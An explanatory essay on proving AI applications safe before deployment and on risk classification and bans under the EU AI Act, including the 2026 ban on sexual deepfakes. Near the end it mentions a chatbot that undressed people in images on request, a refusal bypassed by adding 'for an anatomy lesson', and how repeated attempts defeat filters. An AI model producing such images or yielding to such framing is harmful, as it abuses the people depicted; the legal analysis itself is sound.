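# Proving AI Applications Safe Before Deployment, and Deciding Which Uses to Ban

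## What it means to prove an AI application safe

Premarket safety rules for artificial intelligence require the maker of an AI application to show, before anyone relies on it, that it is safe enough for its job. Governments have long had such rules for medicines and aircraft. The European Union extended the idea to AI in general with its AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026. The act also bans a few uses outright, regardless of the maker's evidence. Applying premarket safety rules to AI requires care with the term, because people use "AI" for several different things, only some of which can be safe or unsafe.

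### Model, system and application

A claim that an AI program is safe is incomplete until it specifies the program's use, because the harm from an error depends on what people do with the output and whether anyone catches the mistake in time. Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, gets 2 labels in every 100 wrong. If a phone app uses it to sort holiday photographs, 10 out of 500 land in the wrong album, and the owner moves them back or never notices. If a hospital uses it on photographs of skin lesions to decide which patients see a dermatologist this week and which wait three months, 10 out of 500 are again sorted wrongly, and some of those ten patients may have melanoma. A real developer would retrain the classifier for the hospital first, which would change the error rate, but the rate is kept fixed here for comparison.

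Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of the computation). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. An AI application is a system that somebody offers or uses for a particular job in a particular setting. The photo sorter and the hospital's triage tool are therefore two applications, although they share a model.

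Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish an AI application from its underlying model. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had elicited the output. The distinction is not always so clear. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. That remedy changed the service, but the data may well have stayed embedded in the model.

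### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers defined most of the remaining terms long before anyone regulated AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. In the hospital, the hazard is a wrong "not urgent" label and the harm is the cancer that spreads while the patient waits. The probability depends on how many patients the tool assesses, how often it errs, and how likely someone is to step in. A hospital that has a nurse look at every "not urgent" photograph can lower the risk without changing the model.

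The AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, but covers more kinds of harm. Article 9, as amended in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to analyse risks to fundamental rights as well as risks to health and safety. A lending program that rejects people because of their ethnicity causes no physical injury and would fall outside the engineers' definition, but it counts under the act. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the act contains no numerical threshold for such harms, so deciding how much bias is acceptable takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

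ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something safe can still carry some risk. They advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can ("protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet") because the public tends to take it as a guarantee. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called residual risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges. The article also limits this test to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

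### Whose system, and for what use

The act divides responsibility mainly between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. The company selling the triage tool is a provider even if it bought the classifier from someone else, and the hospital is a deployer. A person who uses AI to sort family photographs at home is neither, since the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

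If safety belongs to a use, someone has to define that use, and the act gives that task to the provider. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This gives the provider some control over what it has to prove safe. A company might print "for training purposes only" on a tool that it knows hospitals will use on patients. Two parts of the act limit this. Sales material counts towards the intended purpose, so a brochure about shorter dermatology queues would undo the disclaimer. The provider of a high-risk system must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if the provider instructs staff to check every label themselves, it can foresee that some will stop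 checking when they are busy.

### Before release or after harm

A society can control dangerous products without examining them first. It can let anyone sell anything and make sellers pay for the damage. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that bear on the choice:

- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
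- whether the responsible party could pay for the full harm;
- whether anyone would actually sue;
- what each arrangement costs to run.

For the triage tool, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. The provider knows far more about its classifier than any agency does, which favours liability, because the provider then chooses the precautions and pays if it chose badly. But a patient whose cancer went unnoticed for three months may never learn that software set their place in the queue, and without knowing that, they cannot sue. A small provider could also go bankrupt long before it had compensated everybody. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a companion model in which neither instrument alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is weaker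 when the responsible party might not be sued or could not pay in full. Using both is generally better.

The EU uses both. Alongside the AI Act, it has a new directive on liability for defective products. The directive covers software and, according to the European Parliament's summary, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. EUbusiness reports that it eases the victim's burden of proof where a case's scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Public authorities can also act against a product already in use, as Italy's did with ChatGPT.

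### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and which side loses if there is too little of it. American drug law shows what happens when the burden moves. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how, under the federal law of 1906, the government had to show that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market. A 1912 amendment also let the government pursue false therapeutic claims, but only if it could prove intent to defraud. In one case, the government took a former shirt salesman to court for selling horsetail extract as a diabetes remedy and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

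After 107 people died from a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress reversed the burden of proof in 1938, requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) failed to act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically. Congress did not require the agency's express approval until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe. It also required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works.

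In aviation, the industry itself asked for proof before use. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, companies with money in air transport feared chaos in the skies and pressed for federal standards, and the Air Commerce Act followed in 1926. To get a whole design approved, a manufacturer had to file drawings and a signed stress analysis, then pass an inspection and flight tests, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. The first certificate went to a three-seat biplane in March 1927. It covered every exact copy of the plane, and any change needed the government's consent.

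Campaigners want to shift the burden of proof for AI in the same way. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes three advocacy groups as saying that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful." The agency agreed that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed. But it thought mandatory certification of every AI system was impractical, and warned that licensing can favour firms already in the market.

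The standard of proof, as distinct from the burden of proof, is how sure the decision-maker must be before approving an application. In court, a civil claimant and a prosecutor both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove the case with much greater certainty.

Proving an AI application safe means providing enough evidence for the decision at hand, rather than a mathematical proof. A mathematician can prove that a program meets a specification, provided that someone has written the specification down. Nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a melanoma, which is why developers train a classifier. A claim of safety also covers next year's patients, any cameras the clinic buys later, and the habits of its staff. Evidence about these things comes from samples and argument. Article 9 of the AI Act reflects this by requiring testing before release against metrics and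 "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

### Two ways to be wrong

Because the evidence is never complete, some decisions will be wrong. A false approval lets through an unsafe application, and patients with melanoma wait when they should not. A false refusal blocks a safe one, and the hospital keeps its old queue. If the tool would have sorted patients better than that queue does, refusing it harms people.

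False approvals get more attention than false refusals because their victims can be identified. The mother of a six-year-old girl killed by Elixir Sulfanilamide, for example, wrote to President Roosevelt. People whom a refused product would have saved seldom find out. Delay does a milder form of the same harm, but it did eventually draw complaints. As Meadows reports, critics had long found the FDA's drug reviews too slow, and in 1992 Congress introduced fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers. NTIA's worry about licensing also applies here, because a count of refusals leaves out applications that small firms never build because they can't afford to assemble the evidence.

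With a fixed body of evidence, a regulator can reduce one error, approving unsafe applications or rejecting safe ones, only by increasing the other. A stricter standard of proof stops more unsafe applications but also more safe ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but gathering it takes money and time, and patients go without the application during testing.

### Four levels of risk

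Spending that money on a photo sorter would make little sense, which is why the EU regulates AI according to risk. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the EU's rule as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* outlines four levels. The EU bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including disease diagnosis, recruitment and loan decisions, must meet strict requirements to enter the market. Chatbots and content generators have transparency duties, such as telling people that AI generated what they see. Spam filters, video games and most other applications are largely unregulated. The levels apply only to AI systems, as *Risk levels* from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains; general-purpose models have their own requirements. The EU therefore requires proof before release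 mainly for high-risk uses, and much of that requirement has yet to take effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The order of the decisions

A regulator assessing the triage tool must first decide which risk class its use falls in. If the use is banned, the assessment ends there. Legislators must therefore have already decided which uses to ban, and worded the bans so that they don't cover similar but harmless uses. If the use is lawful, the regulator must decide how much residual risk is acceptable and how sure it must be that the tool stays within that limit. It can then work out how much testing would provide that assurance, and whether the test results and other evidence form a sound overall argument,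 which engineers call a safety case. The law may or may not allow the company that supplies this evidence to check it as well. After approval, the provider will eventually retrain the tool, and the regulator must decide whether the old approval still covers the new version.

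## How uses are sorted into risk classes

Under the AI Act, the provider works out which risk class its application falls in before release, and a national authority can overrule it later. For most providers, the question is whether the application is high-risk. Under Article 6, an application can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has its own safety laws, such as a lift or medical device, or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending.

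The act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the authorities that enforce the act will probably start from them. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and the Commission promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The final text had still not been published after the July amendments, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), so some of the draft's interpretations may change.

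A software company might sell employers two tools, one that reads the applications for a vacancy and ranks the applicants, and another that converts their CVs into a standard layout. Both tools handle the same personal data and use a language model, which could be the same one. The act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output, so a converter that followed only fixed rules might not be covered.

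### AI in regulated products

Under the product route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements before sale. Neither CV tool is part of a lift, a toy or anything else on the list, so both have to be assessed under the other route. The hospital's triage tool would probably meet the first condition, because software that diagnoses patients is usually a medical device. It would then be high-risk if medical device law required an outside check.

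A component can count as a safety component because it has a safety function or because its failure could be dangerous. Software that stops a robot arm when a person walks into its cell has a safety function. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save gas, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst a malfunction could cause is a cold house or a higher bill. Software that times the closing of lift doors also meets the failure test, as does lane assistance that could steer a car into a collision, even if the maker sells it as a comfort feature.

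The July 2026 amendments put much of this into the act itself. In the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation, automation or quality control does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The general definition of a safety component also covers failures that endanger property, but this exception mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear how to classify AI that is used only to optimise performance but whose failure could damage property without endangering anyone.

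The amendments also narrow the condition about outside assessment. For example, a product that needs outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals no longer meets the condition. But a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by choosing an easier procedure. Some toy makers may check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission still considers an AI safety component in such a toy high-risk, because the toy belongs to a category that is subject to extra scrutiny under the law.

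The duties that come with high-risk status vary by product. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, so lawmakers have to write equivalent ones into the laws for those sectors. The July amendments moved machinery into this group. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI in machinery by August 2028.

### The list of sensitive uses

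Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so an application is not high-risk just because it falls in one of these areas. The European Commission expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside these lists.

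The employment list includes recruitment and selection, in particular targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The ranking tool evaluates candidates, so the list covers it even if a person makes the final choice. In the Commission's example of such a tool, recruiters may review or override a "top 5 candidates" list, but the system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

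The tool would still be high-risk if the provider required a recruiter to approve every shortlist, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which a person's approval does not change. The act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were a reason to leave the class, providers could use one required safeguard to avoid the other requirements.

Whether a technique counts as high-risk can depend on who uses it. A program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the recruitment use if only the jobseeker sees the results, because the jobseeker runs it and the employer has no control over it. The Commission counts a similar program as high-risk if an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies to show to jobseekers. Jobseekers may not see jobs that the program ranks low, and they cannot easily switch it off.

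The CV converter is also used in recruitment, and the Commission treats such tools as falling within the listed use, so its provider has to look for an exemption.

### Four ways off the list

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does one of four limited jobs. For each exemption, the table gives examples from the European Commission's draft, and the last column gives a job that goes too far to qualify.

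| Exempt job | Example | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
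| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing a benefits officer to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

A provider needs to meet only one of the four conditions and does not have to show separately that the risk is low. Under all four, the system should not materially influence the decision. The Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because every exemption removes protections for people's rights.

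The converter qualifies because the Commission classes changing file formats as preparation, as long as the software gives nothing an evaluative weight. Preparatory tasks are easily confused with narrow procedural ones. For example, the draft describes organising CVs in a searchable database as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The error doesn't affect the outcome, since either category would exempt the tool. A search function that put the most suitable applicants first would not qualify under either category, because the draft treats ranking as evaluation.

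A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The ranking tool does this to every applicant, so its provider could not claim the exemption by calling the ranking "preparatory". Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the sorting to draw conclusions about them.

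Profiling disqualifies a system from the exemption even when the person profiled is not the person the decision is about. The Commission describes a system that checks whether recruitment decisions depart from a company's usual pattern. That task could qualify for exemption, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, which is profiling.

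A provider that claims an exemption must write down which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, then register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. According to Paul Weiss, the Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form after the EU's data protection bodies objected. The provider's judgement stands until authorities ask for the written assessment, which they can do at any time. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

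### Agents and general-purpose assistants

The exemptions suit software that does one small job, but an AI agent carries out a series of linked actions towards a goal and may do many such jobs. A hiring agent, for example, might collect applications from an inbox, reformat the CVs, compare them with the job description and book interviews with the best candidates. If a separate program did each job, the collecting, reformatting and booking programs could qualify for exemptions, but the comparing program could not.

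The European Commission would classify the whole agent as high-risk. When several components jointly influence a decision about a person, it treats them as a single system, and an exemption for one component does not extend to the whole system. Otherwise a provider could split a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts and exempt them one by one. A component can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. A program that sends acknowledgement emails easily passes this test. The test is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps, because the provider may not know in advance which outputs will feed into which decisions. The draft does little to resolve this problem.

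Providers often advertise general-purpose assistants for almost anything. If a provider presents an assistant as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission considers those uses part of the assistant's intended purpose, even if the terms of service forbid them. If the provider has properly excluded hiring, an employer that sets the assistant up to rank job applicants changes its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

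### Adding a use to the list

Parliament and the Council wrote the original list, but the Commission can add uses without a new law, under Article 7. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, which Osborne Clarke's text sets out:

- the intended purpose of the system;
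- how widely people use it, or are likely to;
- the kind and amount of data, especially sensitive personal data;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about such harm;
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or one group in particular;
- how far people depend on the outcome, for example because they cannot opt out;
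- any imbalance of power between them and the deployer, or other vulnerability;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- the likely benefits to individuals and society;
- how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers redress.

The criteria have no weights, and no total score triggers a listing. Suppose the Commission considered software that predicts which applicants for a flat will annoy the neighbours, and that private renting counts as an essential service. Applicants depend heavily on the outcome and have less power than the landlord, but there might be little documented harm and real benefits for the neighbours. Two officials could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to list the use. Reversibility would hardly help them decide, because the harms at issue are to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 7 does not allow officials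 to treat such harms as easily reversible.

The Commission considers human override when deciding whether a kind of use belongs on the list. Once the use is listed, a provider cannot get its own system taken off by showing that a human can override it.

The Commission reviews the list every year. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add to or change the four exemptions, but it would need new legislation to create a ninth area.

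### Points instead of a list

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, its staff complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board Secretariat. It covers matters such as the data, the kind of decision, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. Each answer adds points to a risk score, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the system's level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Safeguards earn points on a separate scale, and a department that reaches 80% of the maximum on that scale may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system at 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II. At Levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision.

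The Canadian method gives weights to considerations much like those in Article 7. This makes the result easier to reproduce, but someone still had to judge how many points an irreversible effect is worth. A system that scores just over 50% also faces stricter rules than an almost identical one just below. Because the scores are added together, low scores on several questions can offset one very serious answer. Canada also lowers a system's score if it has safeguards, whereas the EU requires safeguards because a system is high-risk and doesn't lower its class for having them. Canadian officials fill in the form for systems that their own department wants to use, so they too have a reason to prefer a low score.

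South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a "high-impact" category for AI that operates in a listed area, such as health care, energy, hiring or loan screening, and that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The ranking tool would likely qualify. The CV converter would probably fail the significance test, so it would fall outside the category without needing an exemption. Korean operators first assess their own systems, like providers in the EU, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. EU providers who are in doubt can ask a Commission help desk or the national authorities.

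### How often the answer is unclear

A list of uses should let a company look up the risk class of its AI system. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies, in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not decide about the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been from 18% to 58%. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that share at 5% to 15% for the market as a whole. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

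Those figures are outdated because the institute worked from drafts of the act, before lawmakers had agreed on the final exemptions and long before the Commission published its examples. The sample was also a selection of systems, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole. The 40% figure is a measure of doubt, not an error rate, since a confident classification can also be wrong. To measure reliability, researchers would have to give the same descriptions to several assessors working separately and count how often they agreed. The Commission's worked examples would be a reasonable answer key for part of such a test, but only for cases that resemble them.

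### Whether fixed classes follow the risk

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, criticizes Annex III for assigning a risk class in advance to typical cases. He argues that a law based on risk would assess each system's actual risk. Under the list, a provider whose harmless tool has a listed use must prove that the tool deserves an exemption. But a robot that talks every day to elderly people in care may fall outside the high-risk rules because it is not a medical device, although it could affect their mental health. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

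Ebers's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that good data on harm from AI were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultation. Ebers finds no document explaining how the criteria now in Article 7 were used to choose the original list. Parliament and the Council then proposed further entries with little or no justification. He concludes that the classes are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

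Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Ebers says that the act ignores the benefits of AI, but benefit is one of the criteria for changing the list. His point does hold for an individual provider, which cannot leave the high-risk class by showing that its ranking tool finds better employees. He also counts driverless cars among the dangerous applications that the act leaves out. Most of the act does leave them out, but the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

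The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A company can find out before it builds a ranking tool that the tool will be high-risk, and the European Commission stresses that the class is then the same in every member state. If authorities assessed each system individually, a provider might learn its system's class only after spending money on development, and authorities in the 27 countries could classify the same system differently. Everyone would also have to do some risk analysis, including the makers of the harmless tools that Ebers wants to spare.

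The certainty that the list provides depends on its wording, and appliedAI's 40% figure suggests that the early wording provided too little. The Commission's draft should help, although its part on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages. The draft removes most of the doubt about tools that rank applicants, but near the exemptions, providers still have to judge case by case how much their software influences a decision. This is close to the assessment that Ebers wanted, except that the provider makes it first and has a financial interest in the result.

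## How a use comes to be banned

The AI Act's bans apply no matter how much evidence a provider has that its system is safe. To justify such a ban, legislators need an objection to the use that safety evidence cannot resolve, or has not yet resolved.

### Three grounds for a ban

Some uses violate people's rights however well the system works. Software that infers religion from faces, for example, mislabels people when it guesses wrong, but making it more accurate would expose the religion of more people.

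Other uses are objectionable because people will use the application to do harm and no available safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A better safeguard would remove the reason for this kind of ban.

Legislators may also ban a use because nobody has yet shown that it is safe, even if they do not believe it is dangerous. Good enough evidence of safety should end such a ban.

Article 5 of the act now lists ten prohibited practices, eight from 2024 and two added in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the article forbids practices rather than technologies. A company may therefore sell face-matching software that unlocks phones, but the police may use such software to search a crowd only in rare cases. Article 5 does not give a reason for each ban, so the grouping below is an interpretation.

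| Banned practice | Main ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rights | An accurate score still penalises people unfairly |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Rights | It treats people as suspects for what they are like |
| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Rights | The people in the pictures never agreed |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Rights | Better accuracy exposes more people |
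| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Rights, with exceptions | It scans everyone who walks past |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Rights; safeguards for general tools | The material itself is the abuse |
| Making sexual deepfakes without consent | Rights; safeguards for general tools | The material itself is the abuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Safeguards | The ban depends on significant harm |
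| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Safeguards | The ban depends on significant harm |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Rights and missing evidence | Staff and pupils can hardly refuse, and the science is doubtful |

Emotion recognition is the hardest use to classify. The act's preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis of such systems, which is an objection about evidence. But a vendor could not get the ban lifted by producing an excellent study, because none of the ten bans ends automatically when someone proves a system safe.

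The list is also less consistent than a list based on rights should be. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society organisations, objects that police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition. Travellers at a border are even less able to refuse it than employees are, and the science behind it is no better there. The organisations also object that EU companies may develop and export systems they cannot sell in the EU. If social scoring violates a person's dignity in the EU, it also violates the dignity of people elsewhere.

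### Estimating the harm that remains

When the objection is that safeguards are inadequate, legislators can at least set out the question as arithmetic:

**Harm left = uses × share harmful × severity × (1 − share stopped by safeguards)**

Suppose an image-editing app handles a million requests a year, and 1% of them ask it to undress a real person. If filters stop 95% of these 10,000 harmful requests, 500 get through. Multiplying 500 by the average severity of a case gives the total harm. The formula supports a ban if the harm would exceed the app's benefit even with the best available safeguards. The calculation should assume those safeguards rather than the ones the provider has installed, because a regulator could require better safeguards instead of banning the app.

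The other 990,000 requests are ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph. If each ordinary edit provides one unit of benefit, the 500 harmful images outweigh them all when each image does more than 1,980 units of harm. A fake nude that circulates around a school may well do that much. But if better filters could stop 99.9% of harmful requests, only 10 would get through, and each would have to do more than 99,000 units of harm to outweigh the ordinary edits.

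Suppose that a different app advertises itself as a way to undress people, and that 90% of its million requests are harmful. The same 95% filter would let through 45,000 harmful images, and the app would receive 100,000 harmless requests. A ban would be the better choice if each harmful image did more than about 2.2 units of harm. The result differs from the earlier app's mainly because a larger share of the uses is harmful, which is a reason to treat a purpose-built tool more severely than a general one that people sometimes abuse.

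### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula lets enough small benefits outweigh any harm. If a nude deepfake does a million units of harm, then a million and one slightly better holiday photographs, each worth one unit of benefit, justify it. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be depicted in this way will reject that trade however many photographs are improved. A legislator could give the harm infinite severity, but then one expected case would be enough to ban any image editor.

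A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Users enjoy a nudifier app, but the people it hurts are mostly women who never opened it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That count includes members whose names appeared on a page without any image. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

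The inputs are also uncertain. If the harmful share in the first example could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and the filters could stop anywhere from 90% to 99%, the number of harmful images left ranges from 50 to 2,000. One difficulty is that people who want a forbidden image try again. If a filter stops 95% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that reports a 95% success rate per request may therefore fail to stop most determined users.

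Finally, the comparison assumes that a ban works. If honest providers withdraw their image editors while websites abroad keep generating fake nude images of people, the ban removes the benefit but leaves much of the harm. The formula should therefore include the share of the remaining harm that the ban would prevent, which is hard to estimate, as the EU's newest bans show.

### How the EU came to ban sexual deepfakes

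Nudifier apps turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude. Köver (2026) describes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* how they had spread for years and become easy enough for children to use. But the greatest public outcry was over Grok, a general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. At the start of 2026, its users generated huge numbers of sexualised deepfakes of people who had not consented, including children.

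When the European Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before that scandal, it did not include a ban on such tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account, traces the ban to the negotiating positions that the Council and the Parliament adopted in March 2026. In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, the idea came from Spain. Comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Belgium was also waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the ban could go into this law.

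According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the Council settled its position on the amending regulation on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament followed on 26 March. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, but the two bans did not apply until 2 December, which gave providers time to adapt their systems.

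The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that intimate material made without consent is sexual violence and that AI enables abuse "at scale". Growth in child abuse material had added to the pressure for a ban. Newswav carried a report from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog, that AI-generated child sexual abuse videos had increased more than 260-fold in 2025. An increase that large usually means that the earlier count was very small, and the watchdog can count only what it finds, but the upward trend is clear enough.

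EDRi and its partners accept that the harms are severe but object to this procedure. Under Article 112 of the act, the Commission reviews the list of bans every year and can propose changes. Adding these bans to a package meant for technical simplification bypassed that review and a proper consultation of the people affected. The organisations also suspect that a popular ban made a deregulatory package look better. Their complaint has some force, because a review might also have dealt with emotion recognition at borders. But a review would have taken longer, and the Commission had shown no sign of proposing this ban itself.

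### A ban on purpose, and on missing safeguards

The first new ban, Article 5(1)(ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant to this ban, but it has an exception for people who have a legal right to handle the material, such as police who use it in an investigation and testers who check whether a system complies with the ban.

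Article 5(1a), set out in Osborne Clarke's text, limits these provisions, which could otherwise outlaw almost every capable image generator, since a determined user can make most of them produce a nude. One of the two situations in which a provider breaks the law is when the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. The obvious example is a website that invites visitors to upload a photograph and see the person naked.

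In the second situation, the provider had a different purpose, but the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This situation applies only if a user can get the output without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. It would cover a chatbot that undresses people in images whenever users ask, as Grok did.

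An image generator that produced one nude by accident would probably fall outside the ban, because the output would not be reproducible. One that refused plain requests for nudes but produced them whenever the user added "for an anatomy lesson" would be harder to defend, because its provider could foresee this trick and users would not have to modify anything. Downloading an open model and retraining it to remove its safeguards would be a significant modification. Köver reports that the modified system then counts as a new development and that the person who modified it is liable for it.

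The preamble lists possible safeguards:

- removing unsuitable material from the training data;
- training the model to refuse;
- filtering prompts and outputs;
- detecting abusive users and acting on reports.

The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. In terms of the formula, the provider must raise the share of harmful uses stopped, but neither the article nor the preamble gives a percentage. Article 5(1a) also requires the safeguards to prevent the output "reliably", which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood, and a court may have to decide how much stricter.

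For a general image generator, this ban works much like a safety requirement, although it carries a ban's penalties, because the provider can leave the prohibited category by adding safeguards. The provider does not need anyone's approval first, so an authority may discover that the safeguards are inadequate only after people have misused the system.

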